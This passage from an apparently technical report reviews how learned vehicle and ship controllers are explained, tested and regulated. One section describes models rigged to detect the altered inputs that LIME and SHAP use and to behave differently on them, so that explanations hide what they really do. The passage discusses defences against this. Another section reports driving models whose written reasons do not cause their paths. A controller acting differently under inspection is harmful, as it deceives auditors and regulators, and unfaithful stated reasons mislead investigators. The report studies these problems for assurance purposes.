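They would still use saliency maps, but recommend writing each interpretation as a claim that a test could refute. The claim should name the feature, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and the behaviour that should follow. For the harbour vessel, the claim might be that the map highlights the ferry's position most strongly because the policy has learned to recognise a crossing vessel, and that it will therefore slow down wherever one crosses. The builders would then move the ferry and check whether the harbour vessel still slows down.

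They should move it in the simulator, which keeps the rest of the observation consistent, and check for side effects. For example, if a ferry crosses 60 m from the berth, the vessel will already be slowing down to dock, so a low speed there would not show that it slowed for the ferry.

If the policy passes, the trials with the moved ferry go into the safety case, and the engineers can keep the map in their own notes. In this reply to the critics, explanations remain useful, but the test supplies the evidence.

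### Explanations that a supplier can rig

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes models built to deceive two popular explanation methods. LIME fits a simple model to a network's outputs around one input, and SHAP estimates Shapley values. Both methods alter the input many times and record how the output changes. Many of the altered inputs look nothing like real data, and a model can detect them. The models in the paper discriminated by race on real cases but switched to a rule that did not use race on the altered ones, so the explanations described that rule.

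A dishonest supplier could rig the harbour controller in the same way. On the water, the controller would ignore the ferry's speed. Given an impossible observation, such as a ferry at full speed against the quay, it would switch to a policy that responds strongly to speed. The attribution chart would then wrongly show the controller responding strongly to slow ferries.

*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack. A reviewer with access to the controller can more simply replay recorded encounters in a simulator with a slower ferry and watch the thrust. Honest builders need this check too, because a policy never encounters impossible observations in training. Its outputs on them are more or less accidental, so an explanation that depends on those outputs can be wrong without anyone intending it.

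### Ninety-nine per cent agreement

Builders who use a surrogate usually report its fidelity as a percentage. *ReShap* and *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) both define it as the share of states in which the surrogate and the policy choose the same action:

F = (number of states with the same action) / (number of states)

Suppose the harbour builders record 1,000 trips of 670 seconds each, at one state per second, for a total of 670,000 states. On 100 of these trips the ferry comes close for 67 seconds, which accounts for 6,700 states, or 1% of the total. The policy cuts the thrust when the ferry is some way off but wrongly restores it once the ferry is close. A small decision tree trained to imitate the policy learns "if a ferry is approaching, cut the thrust" and adds no branch for the rare exception. The tree matches the policy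 in 99% of states but mispredicts it in every close encounter. A reviewer who reads the tree will therefore approve a rule that the vessel breaks when the ferry is close, which is when the rule matters most.

The average puts only a weak limit on this kind of error. If a share h of the states is hazardous, fidelity in those states could be as low as

1 − (1 − F)/h

or zero if that is negative. With h = 1%, an average of 99% guarantees nothing and an average of 99.9% guarantees 90%. To guarantee 99% in close encounters, the builders would need an average of 99.99%.

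Measuring fidelity directly in the hazardous states is much easier. By the 3/n rule, 300 close encounters without a disagreement would support an upper limit of 1% on the share of encounters that contain a disagreement. The encounters have to be separate, since 300 seconds of the same encounter are nearly the same test repeated.

Attributions need a different measure because they don't choose actions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets out one called *infidelity*:

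average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here x is the observation, s is the output, I is a change to the inputs and φ is the list of attributions. The formula compares the change in output that the attributions predict with the actual change. Suppose an attribution implies that the thrust cut grows by 10 percentage points for every metre per second that the ferry loses. Slowing the ferry from 6 to 2 metres per second should then add 40 points to the cut. If the policy doesn't respond, the squared error is 1,600. For a change of 0.1 metres per second, it would be 1. A builder who tests only tiny changes can therefore report a low error for a wrong attribution, so the safety case has to state which changes went into the average.

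No fidelity tests of this kind seem to exist for ships. The most similar is the test of the docking trees, which matched the policy closely on average but failed near the harbour walls.

### Cars that give reasons

Some driving models write a reason before producing a path, such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk". These reasons seem like ideal explanations because they come from the same network as the path and anyone can read them. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reason determines the path in four such models.

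The researchers let each model write its reason, then edited the text and had the model continue from the edited version with the same camera images. They deleted some reasons and rewrote others to give a different decision, such as "nudge right" instead of "nudge left". Rewording can shift a path slightly even when the meaning stays the same, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

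| Model and scenes | Shift when the reason is deleted | Shift when the decision is rewritten | Path goes to the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 8% | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | none | too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | under 1% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

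(The shifts are average displacements of the path, as a percentage of the shift with blank cameras.)

AutoVLA's results show why agreement between words and actions isn't enough to establish that the words caused the actions. Its path went to the stated side in 93% of the DriveLM cases, so an auditor who compared the text with the driving would have been satisfied. But rewriting the stated decision moved the path less than half as far as deleting the text did. The most likely explanation is that the words and the path agree because both depend on the same scene. The stated reason could still help a supervisor predict which way the car will go, but it would mislead an investigator who took it as the cause.

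The Alpamayo models responded more to the content of the text, but their stated direction predicted whether the path went left or right no better than chance. The measurement may explain part of this mismatch. Manalu and colleagues judged the side by where the path ended, so a car that moves half a metre left on a road that bends right may still be counted as going right. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended 7 m apart at the median, so many were probably full turns, which are easier to classify.

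The small shifts don't necessarily mean the car is driving badly. If someone changes the text to "the path ahead is clear" while the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should follow the cameras. But then the car isn't acting on its stated reason, so the text isn't evidence of why it brakes.

In another experiment, the team erased the object that a model had named, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The missing object no longer appeared in the new reasons, which is encouraging, but the paths didn't always match those reasons. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its reason from nudging right around a truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed almost the same.

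In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify what matters in a scene. At a green light, for example, the light is the reason to proceed, a pedestrian on the pavement would matter only if they stepped out, and a parked car may not matter at all. They wrote 7,285 questions about such distinctions and put them to ten driving models and three general ones. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance, which is about 46% for this mix of questions.

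Models that answered well were no better at producing the right path for an altered scene. With so few models, however, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.6 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could have missed a moderate link. The answer key is also imperfect. A language model drafted the causal diagrams behind it, and human reviewers had to correct 46% of them.

The way developers make training data may explain some of the gap between a model's explanations and its actions. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) first extracts what the car did from a recorded drive, then prompts vision-language models for a reason that fits both the action and the scene. These reasons are written after the fact, and a network trained to produce them would learn to write plausible explanations. *XCoT-VLA* uses the language only during training.

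*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) surveys a shift from written reasons to spatial and other intermediate representations that are closer to the driving decision. An approver could test these representations by altering one and checking whether the path changes.

### What explanations do to the supervisor

An explanation could be a poor guide to the network and still help a person to intervene at the right moment, but there is little evidence on whether this happens. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* reports a study in which 30 people with training in reinforcement learning were shown a decision tree and situations from the game Ms. Pac-Man, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. This tests whether people can read the tree, but not whether they can predict the original policy. The tree had outperformed that policy,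 so the two must have acted differently in some situations.

An older study, *Why did my car just do that?* (Jeamin Koo and colleagues, 2015), did test drivers, using a simulator with automatic braking. People drove poorly when the car announced only what it was doing ("The car is braking"). They drove better when it gave the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), and most safely when it gave both, although they disliked getting both. So a short, accurate reason can help a driver. The study does not show what happens when the reason is wrong, which is the case that matters for a learned controller whose explanations are doubtful.

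At sea, the study of four deck officers can't show whether explanations improve decisions, because it had no comparison group.

Measuring how much an officer trusts the policy is a poor substitute for measuring whether the officer intervenes correctly. Suppose an officer supervises 100 encounters, and the policy is about to act dangerously in ten of them.

| | Dangerous encounters where the officer takes over | Safe encounters where the officer takes over | Correct decisions | Dangers missed |
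|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 8 of 10 | 20 of 90 | 78 | 2 |
| With explanations | 5 of 10 | 5 of 90 | 90 | 5 |

In this made-up case, the officer trusts the system more, interrupts it less and makes more correct decisions overall, but the number of missed dangers more than doubles. A useful study would therefore include enough dangerous encounters to count the misses separately, and would give some officers misleading explanations to see whether they notice.

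### Controllers that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, argues against relying on explanations of black-box models. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in places, and the user can't tell where. She recommends using an interpretable model from the start, and argues that such models often lose little or no accuracy when the inputs are meaningful quantities. The harbour vessel's speeds, distances and bearings fit that description much better than the camera images used by an end-to-end driving controller.

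Engineers can train a network, extract a readable decision tree from it, and use the tree as the controller, instead of training a readable policy from scratch. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes a method for this. The tree controls the system, the network labels each state with the action it would have chosen, and the tree trains on those labels. Each state is weighted by how much a wrong action could lose there, measured as the gap between the network's estimate of the state's value and its estimate of the value of the worst action.

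This weighting also solves much of the problem with averages. In the earlier example of a slow ferry, the critic valued cutting the thrust at +5 and keeping it on at −18, a gap of 23. In open water the gap might be 0.5. The 1% of states with a close ferry would then make up about 32% of the total weight, and a tree that got only those states wrong would score 68% instead of 99%. But the weights depend on the critic. If the critic hasn't learned that slow ferries are dangerous, those states get little weight, and the tree can get them wrong and still score well.

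Replacing a network with a tree lowered performance in some studies but not in others. Bastani and colleagues' trees did as well as the original networks on two versions of Pong and on balancing a pole on a cart, which are all small problems. The Ms. Pac-Man tree did better than its network. The docking trees, which their designers meant as explanations, did worse than their networks where the vessel had little room. Navigating a harbour is more like docking than like playing Pong, so the builders should expect some loss of performance and measure it near obstacles.

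In return, they would get a controller that a program can check exhaustively. Finding the largest possible thrust in one leaf of a linear model tree takes one line of arithmetic. Checking that no leaf keeps the thrust on when the ferry is close would take at most 312 such calculations for the largest docking tree, and nobody would need to understand the whole tree at once. Fidelity would not be in question, because the tree would be the policy. The vessel would still need trials, because the check covers single commands and not whole trips.

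### The aviation regulator's objectives

Aviation has documented the purpose of explanations more thoroughly than most fields. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which separates explanations for engineers, authorities and accident investigators from explanations for the people who use the system in operation. The paper's first twelve explainability objectives would apply to the harbour vessel roughly as follows.

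| Objectives | What the applicant should do | On the harbour vessel |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 to EXP-03 | List who needs explanations besides the end users, what they need, and the methods that will provide it | Name the engineers, the approver and the investigator, with a method for each |
| EXP-04 to EXP-07 | Report confidence in each output; monitor inputs, outputs and confidence against their limits | Raise an alarm when the wind or the ferry's speed is outside the operational design domain |
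| EXP-08 and EXP-09 | Record the monitoring results and the data needed to explain behaviour afterwards | Keep a log that shows whether the policy received the ferry's position before a collision |
| EXP-10 to EXP-12 | Decide which outputs need explaining to the end user; make the explanations clear and useful for judging the decision | Show the officer why the vessel is turning in a form that helps the officer accept or override the turn |

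Half of these objectives concern confidence, monitoring and records, which don't depend on interpreting the network. An investigator could tell from the EXP-09 log, without an attribution method, whether the ferry was missing from the policy's inputs.

EASA also puts explanation after other evidence. It calls learning assurance, its process for managing data, training and verification, a prerequisite for explainability, which it considers impractical otherwise. It mentions saliency maps only as an example of a possible method for image networks. Validity is one of the five attributes it wants in explanations for end users, along with understandability, relevance, level of abstraction and timeliness.

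The explanation that end users need depends on their role. A system that only improves the information on a display needs nothing beyond existing design rules. A system that acts while a person supervises has to explain enough for that person to override it. A fully autonomous system has no end user to inform, though engineers and investigators still need explanations. EASA also notes that a warning about a malfunction will not increase a user's trust, and a good explanation sometimes has to give such a warning.

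None of this is binding yet. The concept paper describes itself as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and it intends them to support later use in other parts of aviation. A second proposal was due in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025).

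Issue 02 also leaves out reinforcement learning, so it would not cover a controller like the harbour vessel's. The proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still listed Issue 03 as a proposal and asked only that the level of explanation be "fit for the safety and operational context".

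## What road-vehicle regulators have asked for

EASA is still consulting on reinforcement learning in aviation, but road regulators have adopted rules under which a car with a learned controller can be approved. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body known as WP.29, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems.

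Both instruments require the manufacturer to produce a safety case, so officials will have to judge arguments like the one for the harbour vessel. They can demand audits and extra tests if a case doesn't convince them. How much they learn about a trained network will depend on whether they know what to ask for, which WP.29 is still working out.

### One vote, two legal effects

The two texts share a technical foundation but come under different treaties. Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement that the EU, Japan and South Korea apply, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Authorities there check each vehicle model against the rules before it may be sold, a process called *type approval*, and they recognise one another's approvals. GTR 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It has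 no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own law. After the vote, each member should start that process or tell WP.29 why it can't adopt the text, according to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

Countries recognise one another's approvals, so other authorities don't have to repeat the granting authority's review and may not catch a fault in a learned controller that it missed. According to session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) by UNECE, the UN commission that hosts WP.29, the Swiss delegate asked in January 2026 whether the draft regulation's provision on the competence of approval authorities would also cover countries that only receive an approval. The British delegate replied that it covers only the authority that grants the approval.

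A legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the treaty's members six months to object to Regulation 185. If more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation fails. Otherwise it enters into force when the six months end, around 30 January 2027. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* gave a date about a month after the vote, but the notice is authoritative because the Secretary-General is the treaty's official depositary. The one-month figure may have come from the five weeks the UN took to send out the notice. GTR 26 has no such waiting period, since the vote itself establishes it, but it doesn't bind any manufacturer yet.

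### What the manufacturer has to show

Both instruments cover systems that perform the whole driving task within an operational design domain, including those that let the driver look away but hand back control when they reach their limits. Neither covers driver assistance, which includes Tesla's system for private owners as long as the driver must supervise it.

According to Inside Global Tech, the required standard of safety is at least that of a competent and careful human driver. This is stricter than the human average used in comparisons of fleet crash records, but vague. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) proposes that manufacturers explain how they apply the standard, and mentions two approaches, one based on a reference driver and the other on behaviour.

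A reference driver is a set of assumed values, such as a reaction time and a braking rate. Suppose a car cuts in front of an automated one while travelling 10 metres per second slower, and the reference driver takes 1.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The gap shrinks by 12 m during the reaction time and by another 10²/(2 × 7) ≈ 7 m during braking, so the reference driver avoids a collision if the gap is more than about 19 m. A collision after a cut-in at 25 m would count against the system, whereas one at 15 m might not. If the manufacturer had assumed a reaction time of two seconds, the threshold would be 27 m and the collision at 25 m would no longer count against the system under the same standard. An approver therefore has to check the reference driver's assumed values before checking the results.

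The safety case must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft GTR, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), calls the safety case the text's "center of gravity". The manufacturer also needs a *safety management system*, a set of company procedures for finding hazards, reducing risks and monitoring vehicles after sale. For a learned controller, these procedures could specify who may change a weight in the reward and which tests must follow.

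Evidence for the case has to come from simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* states that "no single validation method is sufficient". Sidley adds that manufacturers must understand the limits of their simulators and that authorities judge whether each test environment is suitable. The Michigan group addressed this issue when it compared simulated crashes with Michigan's crash records. Regulators haven't fully resolved it either. Britain and the European Commission have proposed using the approach in Regulation 185 as a basis for virtual testing under other vehicle regulations. Participants at a workshop on the proposal still had to settle levels of credibility, uncertainties and safety margins, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects documents on vehicle rules.

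In May 2026 an organisation called Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the experts noted that an annex to the draft already listed animal behaviours as specifically as those of pedestrians and cyclists. An approver could use such a list to review a controller's observations by checking, for each behaviour, whether the policy receives a cue and how early.

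### Few pass marks

Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria. This has one clear advantage for learned controllers, because a manufacturer can train a policy to pass a fixed list of tests but not to satisfy a reviewer who may ask for a different one.

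The disadvantage is that two reviewers can reach different conclusions from the same safety case. Some requirements in Regulation 185 also have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa, as Britain pointed out in a September 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs.

WP.29's working party on automated vehicles is preparing guidance to make reviews more consistent. According to UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), it sets the regulatory text beside explanations and examples, and covers safety cases, confirmatory tests and the credibility of simulation. The guidance gives examples "without introducing new obligations" (UNECE's *ADS*, 2026), so a manufacturer could depart from it.

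The experts dealt with nearly 60 requests for changes at a meeting in Brussels in July. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the working party sent the revised text to WP.29 in September for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027. If both timetables hold, Regulation 185 will have been in force for more than a month before its guidance becomes official.

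### Records and reports from the road

Vehicles must store data about automated driving, and manufacturers must monitor their vehicles in service and report significant safety events. A record of when the system was active shows whether the car or the person was driving. An investigator who wants to learn why a car hit a pedestrian also needs a log of the policy's inputs, like the one EASA's objectives call for.

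Crashes are too rare to give early warning, so regulators are looking at other signs. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on *safety performance indicators*, which include near misses and risky behaviour. The researchers used recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test how well simple measures separate crashes from normal driving. Each measure's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883 and the predicted time to a collision scored 0.832.

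A measure that scores 0.883 can still raise many false alarms. It might flag 80% of crashes along with 20% of ordinary driving. If one stretch of driving in 10,000 ends in a crash, the measure would raise about 2,500 false alarms for each crash it flagged. An authority could still use it to notice that a fleet follows other cars more closely after a software update, but couldn't treat every flagged event as evidence of a fault.

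Regulators have also faced the problem seen with the harbour limiter, which is stopping in the wrong place. The UN rules use the term *mitigated risk condition* for the state, usually a stop, that a car should reach when it can't continue. For the guidance document, experts drafted an example in which a car fails to reach a safe state in the way its safety case describes. They postponed the question of a car that stops as planned but contributes to a collision because of where it stopped.

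### Rules that name no technology

Siddartha Khastgir, who heads safe autonomy research at Warwick Manufacturing Group, describes Regulation 185 as "technology neutral" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a summary of GTR 26, lists a management system, the three kinds of testing, a safety case and monitoring after deployment. The summary doesn't mention reward functions or explanations of a trained policy, and it doesn't include the International Transport Forum's recommendation that AI in vehicles remain explainable. A manufacturer may still include reward functions and explanations in its safety case, and an official could ask about them in an audit.

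This neutrality suits manufacturers as well as people who would test behaviour without examining the network. In their *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), CLEPA and OICA, the associations of parts suppliers and vehicle makers, said that existing UN regulations remained effective for machine learning as vehicles then used it. An expert from the International Telecommunication Union praised the paper at the time for describing good practice, in which companies develop software, test it, freeze it and only then deploy it. The position is reasonable for a frozen network with a narrow task, but much weaker for a network that performs the whole driving task and changes every month.

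CLEPA and OICA returned to the subject on 19 December 2025, while WP.29 was completing the new rules. They filed *ADS* (2025), a clarification of a statement on the use of AI, alongside the proposed GTR. The working party approved the drafts a month later.

Since the vote, Japan has reopened the question for end-to-end systems. In a paper of October 2026, it accepts that a single network from perception to decision can respond flexibly to traffic and costs less to deploy because it depends less on detailed maps. Its concerns are that people can see little of how the network decides, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposes three steps:

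1. identify the issues that end-to-end driving raises;
2. discuss them, including possible requirements for end-to-end systems alone;
3. amend the rules in line with the conclusions.

End-to-end AI is now on the agenda for a second phase of rule-making, whose first meeting was due in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026. Under the terms of reference, proposals are due by January 2029 and must be performance-based and technology-neutral. A rule that applied only to end-to-end networks would be hard to reconcile with those requirements. The group could avoid this conflict by requiring a result, for example that every manufacturer, whatever technology it uses, reproduce a recorded incident and identify its cause. Manufacturers using a single network would find this harder than those using separate modules.

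### Updates and suppliers

A carmaker may retrain its policy many times after the first approval. WP.29's earlier guidance, which became UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), recommends that updates to AI software should not significantly change a certified function unless the manufacturer resumes certification. It also recommends validating AI systems before deployment. Work on the guidance began in 2020, and it was first a draft resolution and then a draft guidance document.

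In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a different approach, in which manufacturers would run an *AI management system* with procedures for data, model development, verification, changes and monitoring. Authorities would regulate these procedures, so they would not need to write tests for particular AI products or issue new approvals for model updates.

The Dutch proposal would save a lot of work, but the authority would have to trust a process even though the evidence concerns a particular network. Good procedures could require the developer to repeat the full tests after retraining, and an audit could confirm that it did, but neither would make the old version's clean record apply to the new one.

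Approval also becomes harder when one company trains the driving system and another builds the car. Britain has examined whether a supplier could get separate approval for its driving system, so that the system wouldn't have to be assessed again for every car model. The paper lists withheld information and unclear legal responsibility as risks. Suppose the supplier knows that its reward contains no term for keeping clear of cyclists, but gives the carmaker only the network and the test results. The carmaker then can't describe the reward in its safety case, even if an authority asks.

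### A frame of reference for auditors

In March 2025 Britain, also on behalf of Germany, proposed that WP.29 set up a group on AI. Manufacturers were presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions. According to UNECE's *AI* (2025), the officials who had to audit how companies developed these vehicles, and the technical services (testing organisations) that assist them, had no "frame of reference" for the job. An inspector can check brakes against a required stopping distance, but has no agreed way of deciding whether 90,000 simulated trips were enough training, or whether a collision penalty was too small.

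WP.29 agreed to set up the group at the same session. The group was to review existing standards and research, write guidance on good practice, report back, and consider whether more work was necessary. The EU's delegate stressed that the results would not stop countries from drafting their own requirements.

The group sent WP.29 a first version of its reference document in June 2026. UNECE's *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* covers risks to the whole system, such as poor documentation and weak governance, and then risks at each stage of an AI component's life. The stages fit a learned controller quite well, and each has a counterpart among the harbour vessel's possible faults:

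- *Specification:* the engineers leave the speed limit out of the requirements.
- *Architecture and training:* the reward makes one collision every 21 km acceptable.
- *Data:* the simulated ferry always crosses at the 900 m mark.
- *Verification:* the testers try only one ferry speed.
- *Use:* the ferry company introduces a faster ferry two years later.

In April, the group compiled a catalogue of 23 risks, including black-box behaviour, differences between training and real conditions, and insufficient test coverage. Britain wanted to add six organisational risks, including a lack of independence between a system's developers and its verifiers. AMLAS handles that risk with its separate verification team. The vehicle makers and suppliers submitted a shorter catalogue of 14 risks, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In June, OICA and CLEPA used *Artificial intelligence* (2026) to ask for more deletions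 and mergers, a mention of safety benefits, and the removal of a separate paragraph on systematic differences in performance.

In June 2026, WP.29 extended the group's mandate by a year. In July, the chairs supported a rewrite to correct structural weaknesses and separate core ideas from ways of applying them. The new draft appeared in August, and the group plans to submit a formal version for WP.29's June 2027 session, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

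That will be about five months after Regulation 185 is due to take effect, and it still won't give authorities criteria for refusing approval. The draft presents its risk-management practices as illustrative. Sweden's delegate said in March 2026 that WP.29 would eventually need to clarify how approval authorities and technical services should assess AI. A catalogue helps an auditor ask whether the developers considered black-box behaviour, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether an attribution chart with 99% average fidelity is a good enough answer.

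### The European Union

The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. The recitals on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, set out what authorities examine:

- the manufacturer's safety management system;
- whether its safety concept deals with the relevant traffic scenarios, hazards and risks;
- its validation results, particularly those from simulation;
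- the data it reports from vehicles in use.

A national approval authority judges this evidence, usually with help from a technical service, and its approval is valid throughout the EU. The EU can adopt a UN regulation either as a requirement or as an alternative to its own legislation (European Commission, 2025). Inside Global Tech expects the EU to adopt Regulation 185 soon.

The AI Act of 2024 affects cars only indirectly. It places duties on the makers of high-risk AI systems, but Article 2 exempts AI in products covered by the vehicle type-approval laws from most of these duties. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules about AI safety components. These requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, logs, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

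Two of these requirements bear more directly on the disputed evidence than anything in the UN summaries. Developers of a high-risk system must document "what the system is designed to optimise for", which for a policy trained by reinforcement learning is its reward function. They must also make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. So far these duties don't bind carmakers directly, but if the Commission added both to vehicle law, an approver could routinely ask for the reward function and some form of explanation.

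### Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard similar to the UN's. The government must publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Secretary of State then authorises a vehicle if satisfied that it can drive itself safely and legally. A named company, the *authorised self-driving entity*, is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. Secondary legislation sets the detailed rules on evidence, and the government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

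The Act is strongest on what happens after authorisation. Regulators can demand information from the company, and it is a crime to withhold required safety information or give false information. A developer that knew its policy braked for a landmark and not for pedestrians would take a serious legal risk by hiding the finding from an official who asked. The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, not to assign blame. They would have the most use for good records and explanations. Their role is close to the aviation model that the International Transport Forum recommends.

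### The United States

American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. No federal official approves an automated driving system before it carries passengers, although some states require permits. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall. Inside Global Tech found no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force as of May 2026.

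Crash reports are the main evidence that federal officials receive about driving behaviour. In 2026 NHTSA asked for approval to collect these reports for three more years, with changes to reduce the burden on companies and focus on information critical to safety. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes the agency's study of how 81 existing safety standards apply to automated vehicles. Many of these standards concern equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts, and a car that met all of them could still turn into a bicycle lane.

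NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it opened a year-long public comment period on possible chapters about safety cases, safety management systems, remote assistance and advanced testing methods. The new guidance and the work on GTR 26 could bring American companies closer to the safety-case approach, though companies would not have to follow the guidance. The state vehicle administrators' association, AAMVA (2026), supported the draft GTR's preference for performance requirements over detailed prescriptions.

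### China

China led the work on GTR 26 together with the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan, according to Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The Chinese delegate told the working party in January that China's national regulation builds on the GTR draft and adds provisions and detail. The evidence required in China would thus start from the same management system, safety case, tests and monitoring. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology admits vehicle models to the Chinese market, so a manufacturer has to satisfy the government before sale, unlike in the United States.

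More detailed provisions could make Chinese approval decisions more consistent than those under Regulation 185, but they could also lead manufacturers to train controllers specifically for the prescribed tests. If the rules specified cut-ins at only three distances, for example, a policy could handle those distances well and others badly, and an approver would need some unannounced tests to find out.

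### ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

Industry standards give engineers more detail than the law does, and the UN's AI group included all three of these in its literature review.

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. If low sun hides a traffic light from a working camera, the system can work as designed and still cause a crash. Engineers look for such *triggering conditions* and sort driving scenarios by whether they are known or unknown, and hazardous or not. They then fix or restrict the known hazards and search for the unknown ones. The small islands at Sorbuoya would have been a triggering condition for the sector-based observations there, and falsification is one way to search for others.

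ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this standard and ISO 26262, an older standard on equipment faults, to AI components. Its method resembles AMLAS. Engineers derive safety requirements for the component, justify its design and data, verify it, monitor it in use and write an assurance argument. The emphasis on datasets suits a perception network better than a policy that generates its own experience in a simulator. Engineers would need something like the training plan and reward record in AMLAS-RL for such a policy.

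UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centers on the safety case. It lists many topics that the case must cover or justify leaving out, and it requires an independent assessment. For machine learning, the developer must justify the training method and data, show that the network handles variations in its inputs, and control changes after deployment. The standard sets no minimum level of driving performance, so a developer can conform only by making an argument that the assessor accepts.

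None of the three standards binds a manufacturer by itself, but a law can give a standard some force without making it compulsory. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping, requires the people who assess a system to be competent in ISO 26262 and in the forerunner of ISO 21448. A carmaker may use another method, but it will have to persuade an assessor who knows these standards.

### Where each kind of evidence comes in

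Tests and monitoring have the firmest legal basis. A manufacturer can use its reward function or an explanation to support a safety case under Regulation 185, but the clearest written requests for reward functions and explanations are in the AI Act, which applies to cars only through later rules.

| Evidence | Law that binds manufacturers, or will once in force | Templates, future rules and voluntary standards |
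|---|---|---|
| Reward | Regulation 185, if the manufacturer cites it in the safety case | AI Act (what the system optimises for); ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 (justification of training) |
| Observations | Regulation 185 and EU Regulation 2022/1426, through the hazards that the safety case or safety concept must address | ISO 21448 (limits of sensors); ISO/PAS 8800 (data) |
| Explanation | Regulation 185, if the manufacturer cites it in the safety case | AI Act (output that users can interpret) |
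| Tests | Regulation 185 (simulation, track and road); EU Regulation 2022/1426 (scenarios and validated simulation) | GTR 26; ISO 21448; ISO/PAS 8800; UL 4600 |
| Monitoring | Regulation 185 (stored data and safety reports); EU Regulation 2022/1426 (data from use); Britain's Automated Vehicles Act (information for regulators and inspectors); US crash reporting | GTR 26; AI Act (logs); ISO/PAS 8800; UL 4600 |

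## What maritime regulators and classification societies have asked for

A carmaker with a UN type approval can sell the same model in many countries, but every ship needs its own certificates from the country whose flag it flies. This *flag state* certifies that the ship meets international conventions, above all the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, writes the common rules but doesn't approve ships. Most flag states leave much of the inspection to classification societies such as DNV, ABS, ClassNK, Bureau Veritas and Lloyd's Register. The societies also publish their own technical rules, and SOLAS requires a ship to meet the structural, mechanical and electrical rules of a recognised society or an equivalent national standard.

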